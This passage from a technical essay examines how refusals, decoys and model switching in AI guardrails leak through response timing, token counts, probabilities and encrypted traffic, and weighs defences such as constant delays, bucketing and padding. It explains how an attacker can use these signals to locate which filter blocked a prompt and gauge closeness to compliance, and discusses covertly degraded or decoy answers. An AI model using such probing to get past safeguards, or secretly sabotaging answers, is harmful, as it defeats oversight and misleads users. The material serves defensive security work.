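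Researchers and developers objected to the hidden restriction within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage", and the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling". Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. The programmer and blogger Willison reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company said flagged requests would openly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, starting that week.

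The episode shows that a covert limit can cause serious anger even if it affects very few requests. It is weaker evidence of what people think about deception, because many critics also disliked the restriction itself. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic kept for itself a use of the model that it denied to others. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. People might have objected less to a covert safeguard against bioweapons. The episode also differs from the use of decoys, because the weakened answers were still meant to answer the request, while a decoy gives the user nothing useful.

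The Model Spec sets out OpenAI's rules for its models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment never to use system messages (hidden instructions to the model) to intentionally compromise objectivity in the company's own products, such as ChatGPT. This would rule out secretly instructing ChatGPT to slant its answers. Taken literally, the commitment doesn't cover a separate program that replaces an answer after the model has written it, or apps that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

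### Decoys for programs, and notice in advance

Soosahabi and Namsani suggest that decoys may suit systems in which AI agents communicate only with each other, because a decoy there wouldn't directly confuse a person. For chatbots, they accept that clear refusals are sometimes necessary to warn honest users or explain a policy.

But most agents act on behalf of a person or company. If a decoy misleads a company's purchasing agent, the company gets a wrong order or a false report, and may take longer to notice the deception than a person reading the reply would. A provider also can't easily tell whether a program is acting alone or passing the text to a person. Limiting decoys to agents therefore makes more sense when an operator controls both ends of the exchange, or when no honest agent would have reason to make the request.

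An operator could instead publish a notice that flagged requests may receive deliberately useless answers. This is more honest than secrecy, and the decoys can still work. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with decoy vulnerabilities, the warned agent still lost more than a third of its findings. Soosahabi and Namsani suggest testing whether believing that a system may use decoys deters human attackers.

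A general notice helps an honest user much less, because it doesn't identify the false answers and few people will read it. Anthropic disclosed the limit on Fable 5 in the system card, but critics still called it secret. A notice attached to each decoy would solve the honest user's problem, but it would also reveal to an attacker exactly what the decoy is supposed to hide.

The operator could tell users later, for instance by marking decoys in the account history after a week. An honest user could then appeal and warn anyone who had relied on the answer. An attacker would also learn which answers were decoys, but with a week's wait each time, a search that needs a hundred rounds of feedback would take about two years. Telling users later helps only when they can still undo the harm after a week, so it wouldn't have helped a student whose server was under attack at the time.

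### Routing blocked requests to a weaker model

Anthropic now sends many blocked requests to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes how this works for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. When a safety check flags a request, Opus 5 answers if it is about biology, chemistry or the life sciences, and Opus 4.8 answers if it is about offensive cybersecurity techniques. The user sees a notice of the switch, and the reply is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. If she turns switching off, a block pauses the conversation so that she can edit her message or choose a weaker model herself.

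The same arrangement applies to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that "All fallbacks are transparent". The exception is attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning, which these two models block outright. Developers who use the API have to set up switching themselves. Until they do, they get a stop reason and no substitute answer.

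The notice matters even more because users can't always guess that they have set off a check. The checks also scan files, web search results and the model's stored memory, so a document the user never read closely may set one off. Anthropic asks users to report mistaken blocks and uses the reports to narrow the checks.

Anthropic makes Fable 5's biology checks broad on purpose. It doesn't currently recommend the model for professional biology research, because a large fraction of requests in fields such as virology and drug design are handed over to Opus 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends the broad checks on the grounds that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A researcher whose harmless question goes to Opus 5 loses some quality but still gets a real answer. If Anthropic sent decoys instead, the same checks would give false answers to many scientists. An operator that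 relies on decoys therefore has to flag fewer requests, which lets more attackers through.

Visible switching leaves the error oracle in place. An attacker can tell from the notice that a check flagged his request, as clearly as he could from a refusal. The substitute model's name can even reveal which kind of check it was, since Fable 5 passes biology requests to one model and cybersecurity requests to another. Switching silently would hide both facts and still give honest users a real answer, but they would wrongly believe it came from the stronger model. This is similar to the policy Anthropic had to withdraw.

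Even a label doesn't inform everyone who needs to know. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that professional testers couldn't readily tell whether Fable 5 or a weaker model had answered them. This confusion can distort published results about a system, as can decoys that mislead safety testers.

### Separating honest users by something attackers can't copy

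The difficulty with all these options is that the provider can't tell the honest user from the attacker. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) formalizes this for questions where any useful answer could also help an attacker. Each possible answer has a value between 0 and 1 for the honest user and another for the attacker. If the attacker can copy everything an honest user would write before getting the answer, the provider can't reliably give the attacker a different answer from the honest user. So if the provider wants honest users to receive an average value of q, the attacker can get a value of at least Γ(q).

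Suppose a full analysis of a software vulnerability is worth 1 to both an honest user and an attacker. An explanation of the cause, without a working attack, is worth 0.7 to the honest user and 0.3 to the attacker, and a refusal is worth nothing to either. A provider that wants to give honest users 0.7 on average can't keep the attacker below 0.3. To give them 0.85, it has to send the full analysis half the time and the explanation the other half, which gives the attacker 0.65. The paper proves that asking follow-up questions can't lower the attacker's minimum as long as the attacker can copy honest users' answers.

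Decoys don't lower it either, because they are worth nothing to the honest user. They can make the attacker spend longer finding out which answers are real, but the honest user then has to do the same work. The model may even make decoys look better than they are, because its values can't be negative. A false answer therefore counts as no worse than a refusal, although someone who relies on a false answer can end up worse off than before she asked.

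The paper's alternative is a trusted credential, meaning evidence that attackers can't freely copy and that predicts how someone will use the answer. For example, security staff with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and life-science organizations can apply to a similar one for biology. In the earlier example, verifying the defenders behind half of the 10,000 security requests and exempting them from the checks would cut the number of decoys defenders receive from 1,220 to 610. But credentials can be stolen, and a verified employee can misuse the access. Credentials also do little for people who have no employer to vouch for them, or for a student team that needs help during a competition and can't wait for approval.

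## What response time reveals

A caller can measure how long the response to a blocked request took, whether it was a refusal, a decoy or an answer from a weaker model. The login page that returned early for unknown usernames leaked which usernames existed this way, and TLS servers leaked the result of a padding check even when their error messages were identical. Cryptographers worry about differences of a few millionths of a second, but the differences can be whole seconds in a language model with several guardrails.

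### Where a request leaves the system

Suppose a request goes through an input filter, the model and an output filter, and the caller receives nothing until the last check is over. In this invented example, the input filter takes 0.1 seconds and the output filter 0.3. The model needs half a second to start and then writes 100 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues found that ProAct generated an average of 814 extra tokens to produce a decoy for a harmful request, which would take about 8.1 seconds at 100 tokens a second.

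| What happens to the request | Time until the reply |
|---|---|
| The input filter refuses | 0.1 s |
| The model writes a 30-token refusal | 1.2 s |
| The model writes a 500-token answer, which passes | 5.9 s |
| The output filter blocks the 500-token answer and sends a short refusal | 5.9 s |
| The model refuses, and a decoy replaces the refusal | 9.3 s |
| The output filter catches the 500-token answer, and a decoy replaces it | 14.0 s |

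Even if all three refusals have the same text, the caller can tell from the delay which component refused. The slowest refusal is the most informative, because it means the model answered and only the output filter blocked the answer.

The decoys are slower still and can take nine seconds. A real answer can also take that long if it has enough tokens, but a 200-token answer should take about three seconds. A caller can therefore recognize a 200-token decoy that arrives after nine.

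The estimate of 8.1 seconds may be too high, because Zhao and colleagues counted tokens rather than seconds, and some of the tokens come from repeated votes by the surrogate judge, which could run in parallel. But the contrast with ordinary requests is large, since ProAct generated only 3.4 extra tokens for those. An output filter in the same comparison, made up of three language-model agents, generated about 2,000 extra tokens for an ordinary request and 3,700 for a harmful one, so its running time could also reveal whether it had classified a request as harmful. The input filter generated two extra tokens in both cases.

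ProAct's delay also depends on how many attempts it needs. Successful decoys took 1.3 attempts on average with the weakest surrogate judge and 2.6 with GPT-5 as the judge. Decoys that never convinced the judge took longer because they used up all the attempts. Since a better judge hardly lowered the attack success rate, an operator worried about timing might prefer a lenient one, or write the decoys in advance. Having a decoy ready too early is better than having it late, because the operator can hold back an early one.

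Some delays reveal that a request was nearly blocked. If one of OpenAI's extra safety checks delays a reply, the caller can guess from the unusual pause that his request triggered the check and passed it. HoneyTrap's deliberate delays may also warn an attacker that the system has detected him.

### How many replies an attacker has to time

Smaller differences are harder to detect because network delays vary from one request to the next. Suppose two kinds of refusal differ by 50 milliseconds on average, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds. If the attacker times n replies of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

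200 × √(2/n) milliseconds.

For the 50-millisecond difference to equal three standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce, he needs

n = 2 × (3 × 200 / 50)² = 288

replies of each kind, or 576 in all. Even then, the difference he measures will fall short of three standard errors about half the time, because it varies around 50 milliseconds.

The number of replies an attacker needs to tell two kinds apart by timing grows with the square of the noise and shrinks with the square of the difference in response time. If the difference were 25 milliseconds, the attacker would need 1,152 replies of each kind. If a decoy takes eight seconds longer than an ordinary answer and the noise has a standard deviation of two seconds, two of each are enough.

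Once he knows the two averages, he can classify a new prompt by checking which one its delay is closer to. If he times the prompt once, he is wrong 45% of the time, hardly better than guessing. If he sends it 288 times and averages the delays, he is wrong less than 2% of the time. Closing accounts after ten refusals would make this very laborious, but it would do little to hide an eight-second difference.

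Random delays are an inefficient defence. Suppose the operator adds a random delay of between zero and one second to every reply. This adds half a second on average to both kinds of refusal, so the difference between them is still 50 milliseconds. The standard deviation of the noise rises from 200 to about 351 milliseconds, so the attacker needs 888 replies of each kind instead of 288, about three times as many. Honest users also wait half a second longer on average. To make the attacker collect 100 times as many replies as he would without delays, the operator would need random delays of up to nearly seven seconds.

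Even these figures may overstate how well the defence works. Real network delays don't follow a bell curve, because a few replies arrive very late and none arrives before a certain minimum. An attacker who compares the fastest replies of each kind can sometimes tell the kinds apart with fewer replies than the formula gives.

### Leaks measured on real services

The main timing studies of commercial language models tried to infer what other people had asked, and did not time guardrails. They show that differences in computing time can still be measured over the internet.

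Prompt caching is one reason response time can leak information. A provider stores the model's intermediate results for a prompt, and if a later prompt begins with the same text, the model reuses them and starts its answer sooner. If customers share the cache, a fast reply can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt that began with the same text.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. For each test, they timed 250 replies to prompts that should have been in the cache and 250 to new ones. The prompts were strings of 5,000 random letters, so nobody else could have sent them. The tests detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers. A test of a chat model cost at most $8.44. With much shorter prompts, cached and new prompts became almost impossible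 to tell apart by response time.

More than half of the services also reported their own processing time, often in undocumented fields of the response. Reading these fields lets an attacker avoid the network noise. If the noise in the earlier example fell from 200 to 20 milliseconds, the attacker would need three replies of each kind instead of 288. An operator who wants to hide timing differences should start by deleting such fields.

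Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing the cache between organizations. *CacheProbe* (2026), a later audit of gateways that pass requests on to model providers, describes how an attacker could reconstruct someone's prompt one token at a time. Gu and colleagues had tried this and failed, partly because testing a guess puts the guess into the cache. They also note that an earlier attack, simulated without network delay, needed more than 200 measurements per token. The realistic danger seems to be that an attacker could confirm a prompt they already suspect.

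A second cause is that models generate predictable text faster. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) describes several methods that have this effect, such as speculative decoding. In this method, a small model drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which saves time whenever the draft is right. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on easy requests as on hard ones, while GPT-4 in June 2023 showed no difference.

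Carlini and Nasr mostly studied an eavesdropper who saw only encrypted traffic. They could tell medical questions from programming questions on ChatGPT's website about 80% of the time after a single message, using the timing and size of the packets. The patterns they had recorded for GPT-3.5 stopped working after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

The experiments did not cover refusals, but a stock refusal is very predictable text. A small draft model should predict its wording accurately, so the refusal may stream faster than an ordinary answer, and an eavesdropper might recognize it by its pace.

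The closest measured case to a withheld answer comes from databases. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) studies systems that find all the records matching a query and then remove those the user may not see. The user gets the same empty reply whether the system removed matches or found none, but the search takes longer if there were matches. The paper demonstrates this timing difference on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and builds on it to recover whole hidden records.

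A hospital's language model that searches patient files could easily reveal, through its response time, whether someone has a file. If it looked up Ms Jones's file before deciding to withhold it, "I can't discuss individual patients" might arrive later for her than for a made-up name. It could avoid this by checking the caller's permissions before it searches.

### Making every reply take the same time

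The most thorough defence is a constant response time. *Isonomy* (2026), a proposal for hiding cache timing, states the basic constraint: "A token cannot leave before it exists". An operator can only delay replies, so every reply has to take as long as the slowest one. In the filter example, a user whose answer was ready after 5.9 seconds would wait 14 seconds.

The delay is even greater for a service that streams, which means it shows the answer as the model writes it. Without the output filter, the user in the example could start reading after 0.6 seconds. To hide the outcome of every check, the operator has to hold back the first word until the output filter has read the whole answer and the decoy system has had time to replace it. The user then waits more than 20 times as long to see anything.

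The operator could check and release the answer one paragraph at a time. The caller could start reading sooner, but a block partway through would reveal roughly which paragraph triggered the filter, and the operator could no longer substitute a decoy for the paragraphs already released.

Carlini and Nasr propose sending one token at fixed intervals, and an empty message whenever no token is ready. An interval of 10 milliseconds adds almost no delay but increases traffic by 50% to 300%. An interval of 80 milliseconds increases traffic by less than 10% and delays each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. This works against an eavesdropper, who can't tell the empty messages from the full ones. But the caller decrypts the messages and still sees exactly when the first real token arrived.

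A constant response time adds less delay if the operator shortens the slowest case. For instance, if a new decoy isn't ready after six seconds, the system could send one prepared earlier, so all the replies in the example could go out at six seconds instead of 14. Longer answers would still need a later deadline or a limit on their length.

Delaying a reply doesn't have to waste computing power. *Mirage* (2026) describes a defence that reuses cached results but delays the reply so that the prompt appears uncached. At worst, users wait as long as they would without a shared cache, and the provider still saves the computation. An operator could likewise stop processing a refused request immediately and send the refusal later.

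The saved work can also leak information indirectly. When one request finishes early, other requests on the same machine, possibly including the attacker's, may run faster. *Isonomy* treats this as a separate channel and proves a limit on what an attacker can learn from it. The limit depends on how much the first request affects the attacker's own requests.

### Rounding delays up to a few fixed values

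In 2009, Boris Köpf and Markus Dürmuth proposed a compromise, called bucketing, for cryptographic software. The program replies only at a few fixed times and holds each result until the next of those times. With replies allowed at 6 and 15 seconds, the example's first four outcomes would all arrive at 6 seconds, so the caller could no longer tell from the delay which component had refused. But both kinds of decoy would arrive at 15 seconds, which would expose them.

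Bucketing can reduce a leak enormously in cryptography. Dantas, Gay and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems with Non-Deterministic Timing Behavior*, give the maximum number of bits that n measurements can reveal if there are k different delays:

log₂ C(n + k − 1, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Their example is a program with a 512-bit key and 512 possible running times. After 153 measurements the limit is 512 bits, so in the worst case the attacker has the whole key. With three buckets, the same 153 measurements reveal at most 14 bits.

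The general formula, n × log₂ k, would allow about 242 bits for three buckets. The limit here is much lower because its formula comes from work on blinding, in which the software randomly disguises each input before processing it. The attacker then can't choose inputs that produce a particular delay, and he can learn only from how often each delay occurs, not from the order of the delays. Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, proved that blinding and bucketing together preserve a standard form of security for public-key encryption.

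A guardrail can't disguise the request in this way, since it has to react to what the caller wrote. Terauchi and Antonopoulos show in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing* how badly bucketing can fail when the caller's choice of input affects the delay. Their example has only two buckets. Each query names a position in a secret string of bits, and the reply is fast or slow depending on the bit at that position. An attacker recovers a 512-bit secret with 512 queries. Two buckets can similarly give a guardrail's caller a yes/no answer for every prompt, so which outcomes share a bucket matters much more than how few buckets there are.

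Real computers also miss the fixed times slightly. When Dantas and colleagues built bucketing into Java programs and the Linux operating system, results came out within a short interval after each boundary instead of exactly on it. Bucketing still reduced the capacity of the timing channel by 84% in the Java programs and 78% in Linux. Their software immediately released any result that missed the last bucket, which gives an observer additional delays to tell apart. A decoy loop that occasionally runs very long would cause the same problem.

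### Predicting how long a reply should take

An operator often doesn't know the slowest case in advance. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposes a method that adjusts as it runs. A separate program, the mitigator, predicts when each output should leave and holds any early output until then. If every output is ready on time, an observer sees only a schedule they could have predicted. If one is late, the mitigator switches to a slower schedule, for instance by doubling the predicted time. The observer learns something from each switch, but doubling soon covers even very slow outputs, so there are few switches.

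Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, extended this to services that answer requests from many users. The mitigator can predict a different time for each type of request, as long as the type is public. A type that is late more than a set number of times, l, then shares its penalties with the others. For M requests of R types and a longest possible running time of T, the leak is at most

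log₂(M + 1) × ((R − 1) × (l + 1) + log₂(T + 1) + 1) bits.

The first factor is the number of bits needed to specify when each switch happened, and the second is an upper limit on the number of switches. Because M appears only inside a logarithm, going from 100,000 requests to a million raises the limit on the leak by only about a fifth.

In a test on a web page that needed 49 requests to load, the method made loading about 30% slower and limited the leak to 850 bits per 100,000 requests. With the fewest request types, which gives the tightest limit, loading took almost three times as long.

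The 850-bit limit corresponds to about 50 switches, so no more than about 50 of the 100,000 requests would stand out by being late. An attacker needs only one prompt that gets past the guardrail, so even 850 bits could help, but a yes/no answer to every request could reveal far more, up to 100,000 bits.

The types have to depend on things the caller already knows, such as the model or maximum length he chose. They can't depend on whether a request is harmful, because the delay must hide that. Harmful requests with slow decoys therefore share a schedule with ordinary requests, and a few late decoys would slow down everybody's replies. An attacker could cause this slowdown on purpose. The mitigator also holds back the first word of an answer until the scheduled time, so it conflicts with streaming just as a constant delay does. A service that processes requests in bulk and returns the results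 the next morning can use any of these defences with almost no effect on its users.

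## What response length, streaming and token probabilities reveal

Even if an operator gives every blocked request the same text after the same delay, the rest of the response can still leak information. The caller can read any token counts and probabilities returned with the text, and can see where a streamed answer breaks off. An eavesdropper can measure the size of each encrypted packet, but can't read its contents.

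### Token counts and interrupted streams

Providers usually charge by the token, so many of them report a count with each reply. Suppose a service has an input filter and an output filter, and returns the same 12-token sentence for every block. If it reports the tokens the model actually wrote, the caller might see one of these counts:

- 0, because the input filter blocked the request before the model started
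- 30, because the model wrote a refusal of its own, which the service replaced
- 500, because the model wrote a full answer, which the output filter blocked

An attacker could draw the same conclusions from response delays as from the token count, but network noise might force him to time hundreds of replies. The token count is exact, so a single reply is enough. A count that included the tokens used in writing a decoy would expose the decoy too. To prevent this, the operator can report only the tokens in the text it sends, and either absorb the cost of the rest or add it to a monthly bill.

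Stopping a streamed answer partway reveals more than blocking the whole answer would. If the output filter checks every 50 tokens, a 500-token answer can stop at any of ten places or pass, so there are 11 possible outcomes, which reveal at most about 3.5 bits. The caller also keeps any text received before the block. If one version of a request gets 50 tokens before the block and another gets 400, the caller can see which version did better.

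Even an empty response can reveal something about the filter. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 returns a refusal code and no text when it refuses. In one test, the same forty digits drew no refusals when written compactly, but 44% of the requests failed when the digits had spaces between them. The expected answers were the same, so the filter was probably reacting to the prompt rather than the output, though the paper presents this as unproved.

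### Probabilities behind identical refusals

Some interfaces return token probabilities along with the text. Suppose two prompts both get the reply "I can't help with that." For the first, the model gave the opening word a probability of 99.9%. For the second, it gave that word 60% and most of the rest to "Sure". The refusals look the same, but the second prompt came much closer to getting an answer.

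If a model complies with a prompt 1% of the time, token probabilities may reveal that rate in a single reply. Without them, the caller would need 100 tries on average to see it comply once.

*Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a training method that, like William_S's proposal, has the model begin each refusal with a special marker. The operator can use the marker's probability to adjust how often the model refuses without retraining it. A caller could use the same number to measure how close he was to success, so the operator has to withhold the marker's probability as well as the marker. (Some interfaces even let callers alter the probabilities, which is the attack that Strategic Deflection tries to withstand.)

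### Scores that identify the withheld item

Typed decision models choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, and return a score for every option. Companies use them to sort cases and decide which need a person's attention. *TUPLE-Bench* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a model can return its scores without revealing a secret.

In one of their scenarios, a dispatcher who handles merchants' claims may learn that a parcel is late, but must not find out why. The cause might be a missed transfer, for example, or a backlog in sorting. The model reads an internal report that reveals the cause. It then chooses from 16 possible causes and a further option, "withhold", with instructions to withhold anything the dispatcher isn't allowed to know. Yang and colleagues ran 1,440 invented cases of this kind through nine models. Whenever a model chose "withhold", they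 ignored that option and checked whether the highest remaining score belonged to the true cause. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Chose "withhold" | True cause had the top remaining score | Cause revealed either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Mercury Decide | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| JevK5 | 92.6% | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| Clef-flash | 32.3% | 87.5% | 93.7% |
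| OpenJev | 0% | – | 96.9% |

The last column also counts the cases in which the model chose the true cause. It ranges from 91.9% to 99.9% across all nine models, compared with about 6% for random guessing. A tester who looked only at the chosen option would have given Sage an almost perfect result. The operator could fix nearly all of Sage's leak by returning the word "withhold" without any scores, but this would do nothing for OpenJev.

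Removing the secrets from the list reduces the leak but doesn't stop it. In a second test, the models chose among four broad categories, such as "delay" and "damage", and the causes weren't options. An attacker who knew the right category and had narrowed the cause down to two possibilities would be right half the time by guessing. Seeing only the model's chosen category, the attacker was right in 51% to 58% of cases, depending on the model, and seeing the scores for all four categories raised this to 63% to 75%. The cause apparently affected how sure the model was of each category.

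Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the attacker a lot of knowledge in advance and that their cases are synthetic. The scores are also ratings of whole answers, not token probabilities, so the percentages don't carry over to chatbots.

Withholding the scores leads honest users to make worse decisions. Yang and colleagues simulated three kinds of decision, such as whether to send a case on automatically or pay for a review. Compared with the category alone, the full output lowered the average cost by 10% to 76% in all 27 combinations of model and task. They therefore propose replacing the scores with standard values that lead to the same decisions. On three models, this reduced the attacker's success from 62–76% to 51–59%, while rounding the scores to one decimal place left it at 59–67%. But the method preserves only the decisions that the operator specified in advance, so a developer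 who wanted the scores for something else would get misleading numbers.

### Refusals with a fixed wording

A model can produce nearly uniform refusals without any guardrail. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, refused 144 times without giving a reason, and 72% of those refusals were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." An eavesdropper may recognize this sentence by its pattern of packet sizes.

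Newer models refuse this way less often. Refusals without a reason made up 92% of GPT-4o's refusals, but 23% of GPT-5's, 9% of GPT-5.3's and 4% of Claude Opus 4.6's. The newer models usually explained what was wrong with the request, in more varied words. Li and colleagues don't report how many of these longer refusals were identical. Callers can still easily recognize a refusal despite the varied wording, because at least 98% of the three newer models' refusals declined the request explicitly.

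Varied refusals may be harder for an eavesdropper to recognize by their size, but a guardrail that replaces them all with one sentence removes that advantage.

### Reading an encrypted stream

A streaming service sends each token, or a small group of tokens, as soon as the model has produced it. Encryption hides the text of each message but not its length, because the usual methods add the same number of bytes to every message. An eavesdropper can subtract that number to find how many characters the token had. Some services resend the whole answer so far with each new token, so the eavesdropper subtracts the size of the previous message.

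*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) showed how much text an attacker can recover from token lengths. Its example "I have an itchy rash" has five tokens. If each token after the first includes the space before it, the lengths are 1, 5, 3, 6 and 5. Many other sentences have the same lengths. Even "She has a … and a …", with only a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun missing, can be completed in almost 800,000 ways.

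Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to find the most likely sentence, using GPT-4's answers, which reuse many phrases, especially at the start. A second model reconstructed the rest of the answer one sentence at a time, using the previous sentence as context. In a test on 10,000 answers, the first reconstructed sentence matched the real topic in 54.5% of cases and was very close to the original in 29%. For whole answers, the topic matched in 38% of cases. The researchers used an automatic similarity score to decide what counted as a match.

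The attack worked less well on some real traffic. On OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs, the share of first sentences with the right topic fell to 18%. An attack model trained on general web text instead of GPT-4's answers reached only 5%, even in the laboratory test.

Weiss and colleagues didn't test refusals, but they point out that refusals are predictable and often repeat the subject of the request, as in "I can't assist with creating content that could be used for phishing". An eavesdropper who reconstructs such a sentence learns both that the model refused and what the user asked about.

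Weiss and colleagues found the weakness in 11 of the 16 services they examined. Cloudflare, which runs one of them, responded by adding text of random length to each message.

### Whisper Leak

An eavesdropper doesn't need to reconstruct any text to learn a conversation's topic. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could identify conversations about one subject from packet sizes and the intervals between packets.

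Researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to detect the money-laundering question using 80 of the versions and tested them on the other 20. For 17 of the models, they project that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the money-laundering conversations without false alarms, even if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering.

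The experiment is too small to establish that. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had caused a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 3,900, at 95% confidence. That rate would produce 2.6 false alarms in 10,000 unrelated conversations, or about 13 for every correct detection. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about the projection. But an eavesdropper who watched the same person for weeks could combine evidence from many conversations.

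They also tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, one of the most exposed models. They measured the attack's success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier.

| Defence | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets at random | 98.1% | 93.3% |

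Random padding does so little here partly because it doesn't change the number or timing of messages, so a ten-token refusal still arrives as ten messages. Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models tested. Gemini 1.5 Flash already sent about 55 tokens at a time, and fewer than 1% of the projected detections on it would have been correct.

McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding, which McDonald and Bar Or think probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. Other providers declined to act or never replied.

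### Newer traffic studies

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models on their own server. The prompts fell into six categories, including code, mathematics and adversarial requests. A classifier given only the response traffic identified the category correctly for 67.4% of exchanges whose prompts were not used in its training, compared with 16.7% for guessing. It recognized 71% of the replies in what appears, from the order of the list, to be the adversarial category. There were only ten prompts per category, so these figures could change a good deal on real traffic.

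Hiding either packet sizes or timing left most of the leak in place. Accuracy fell to 59.0% without packet sizes and to 60.1% without timing. Hiding only the response isn't enough either, since the size of the encrypted request alone gave 51.7% accuracy.

The classifier could also tell from the traffic which of the ten models had answered, with about 96% accuracy, and could even distinguish two models that came from the same base model. If a provider passes blocked requests to a weaker model, an eavesdropper might therefore detect the switch. The caller can measure the same traffic and might also detect the switch, even if the provider does not disclose it. The test was easier than real surveillance, because the classifier had examples from every candidate model and nobody else was using the server.

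Speculative decoding can also leak information about queries through packet sizes. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) cites an attack that used the number of correctly drafted tokens in each packet to identify queries with over 90% accuracy.

### Rounding lengths up

Rounding reply lengths up can remove some of the differences that random padding only blurs. Suppose a service's replies have between 1 and 4,096 tokens. An eavesdropper who sees the exact length learns at most log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. If the service pads every reply to the next power of two, the eavesdropper sees one of only 13 lengths (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 4,096) and learns at most log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits.

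In the worst case, a reply of 2,049 tokens grows to 4,096, almost twice its size. If all lengths were equally common, total traffic would grow by about a third.

Refusals can still be detectable even when response length reveals fewer bits. Suppose 2% of all replies are refusals of exactly 30 tokens, and 1% of ordinary answers have between 17 and 32 tokens, spread evenly. Without padding, a 30-token reply has a 97% chance of being a refusal. If replies of 17 to 32 tokens are all padded to 32, a 32-token reply still has a 67% chance of being one.

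To hide refusals, the operator has to make them the same length as many ordinary answers. If it pads every reply to at least 512 tokens, and 60% of ordinary answers are no longer than that, only about 3% of the replies of that length are refusals. Each refusal becomes 17 times as long, but 512 tokens of English are only about 2,300 characters, so the extra data hardly matters on a normal connection.

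If the service streams replies, it has to keep sending filler at the pace of a real answer after the refusal ends. At 100 tokens a second, a reply padded to 512 tokens takes about five seconds. The user doesn't have to wait, because the app can display the refusal immediately and discard the filler. Padding hides nothing from a caller, because the caller can discard the filler too.

### What the defences cost users

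The main defences protect against different people:

| Defence | What the caller still sees | What an eavesdropper still sees | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding lengths up | Everything | Which size group a reply is in, and its timing | More data |
| Sending tokens in groups | Nearly everything | The size and timing of each group | Text appears in jumps |
| Withholding probabilities | Text, length and timing | Everything he saw before | Developers lose a measure of confidence |
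| Holding output until checks finish | The final text and its delay | The total size and the delay | A wait before the first word |

At 100 tokens a second, tokens sent in groups of five arrive every 0.05 seconds, which most readers wouldn't notice. Groups of 55 arrive about every half second, so the text visibly jumps, but the eavesdropper gets far fewer measurements.

Withholding probabilities doesn't affect people who only chat with a model, but it makes it harder for developers to decide which answers need checking. In TUPLE-Bench, the system from TypeSafe could route 95% of cases without a review when it returned all its scores, and 88% when it returned only the category. An operator could give the scores to verified customers and withhold them from everyone else.

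Holding the output until the checks finish is the only one of the four that hides where a filter stopped an answer. It also keeps the caller from receiving the start of an answer that the filter later blocks. But the user may wait several seconds for the first word, as in the earlier timing example. Delaying only the first word doesn't help enough, and *Mirage* warns that it is unsafe for streaming, because tokens generated during the delay could then arrive in a burst.

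An operator that holds an answer until it is complete can also send it as a single message, padded to one of a few fixed sizes. The eavesdropper then sees only the padded size and the delay, not individual tokens. The operator has to do this for every reply, because holding or padding only the refusals would reveal which replies are refusals. A hospital could accept the delay for questions about patients, where waiting a few seconds does little harm, and keep streaming in a separate service for general questions.
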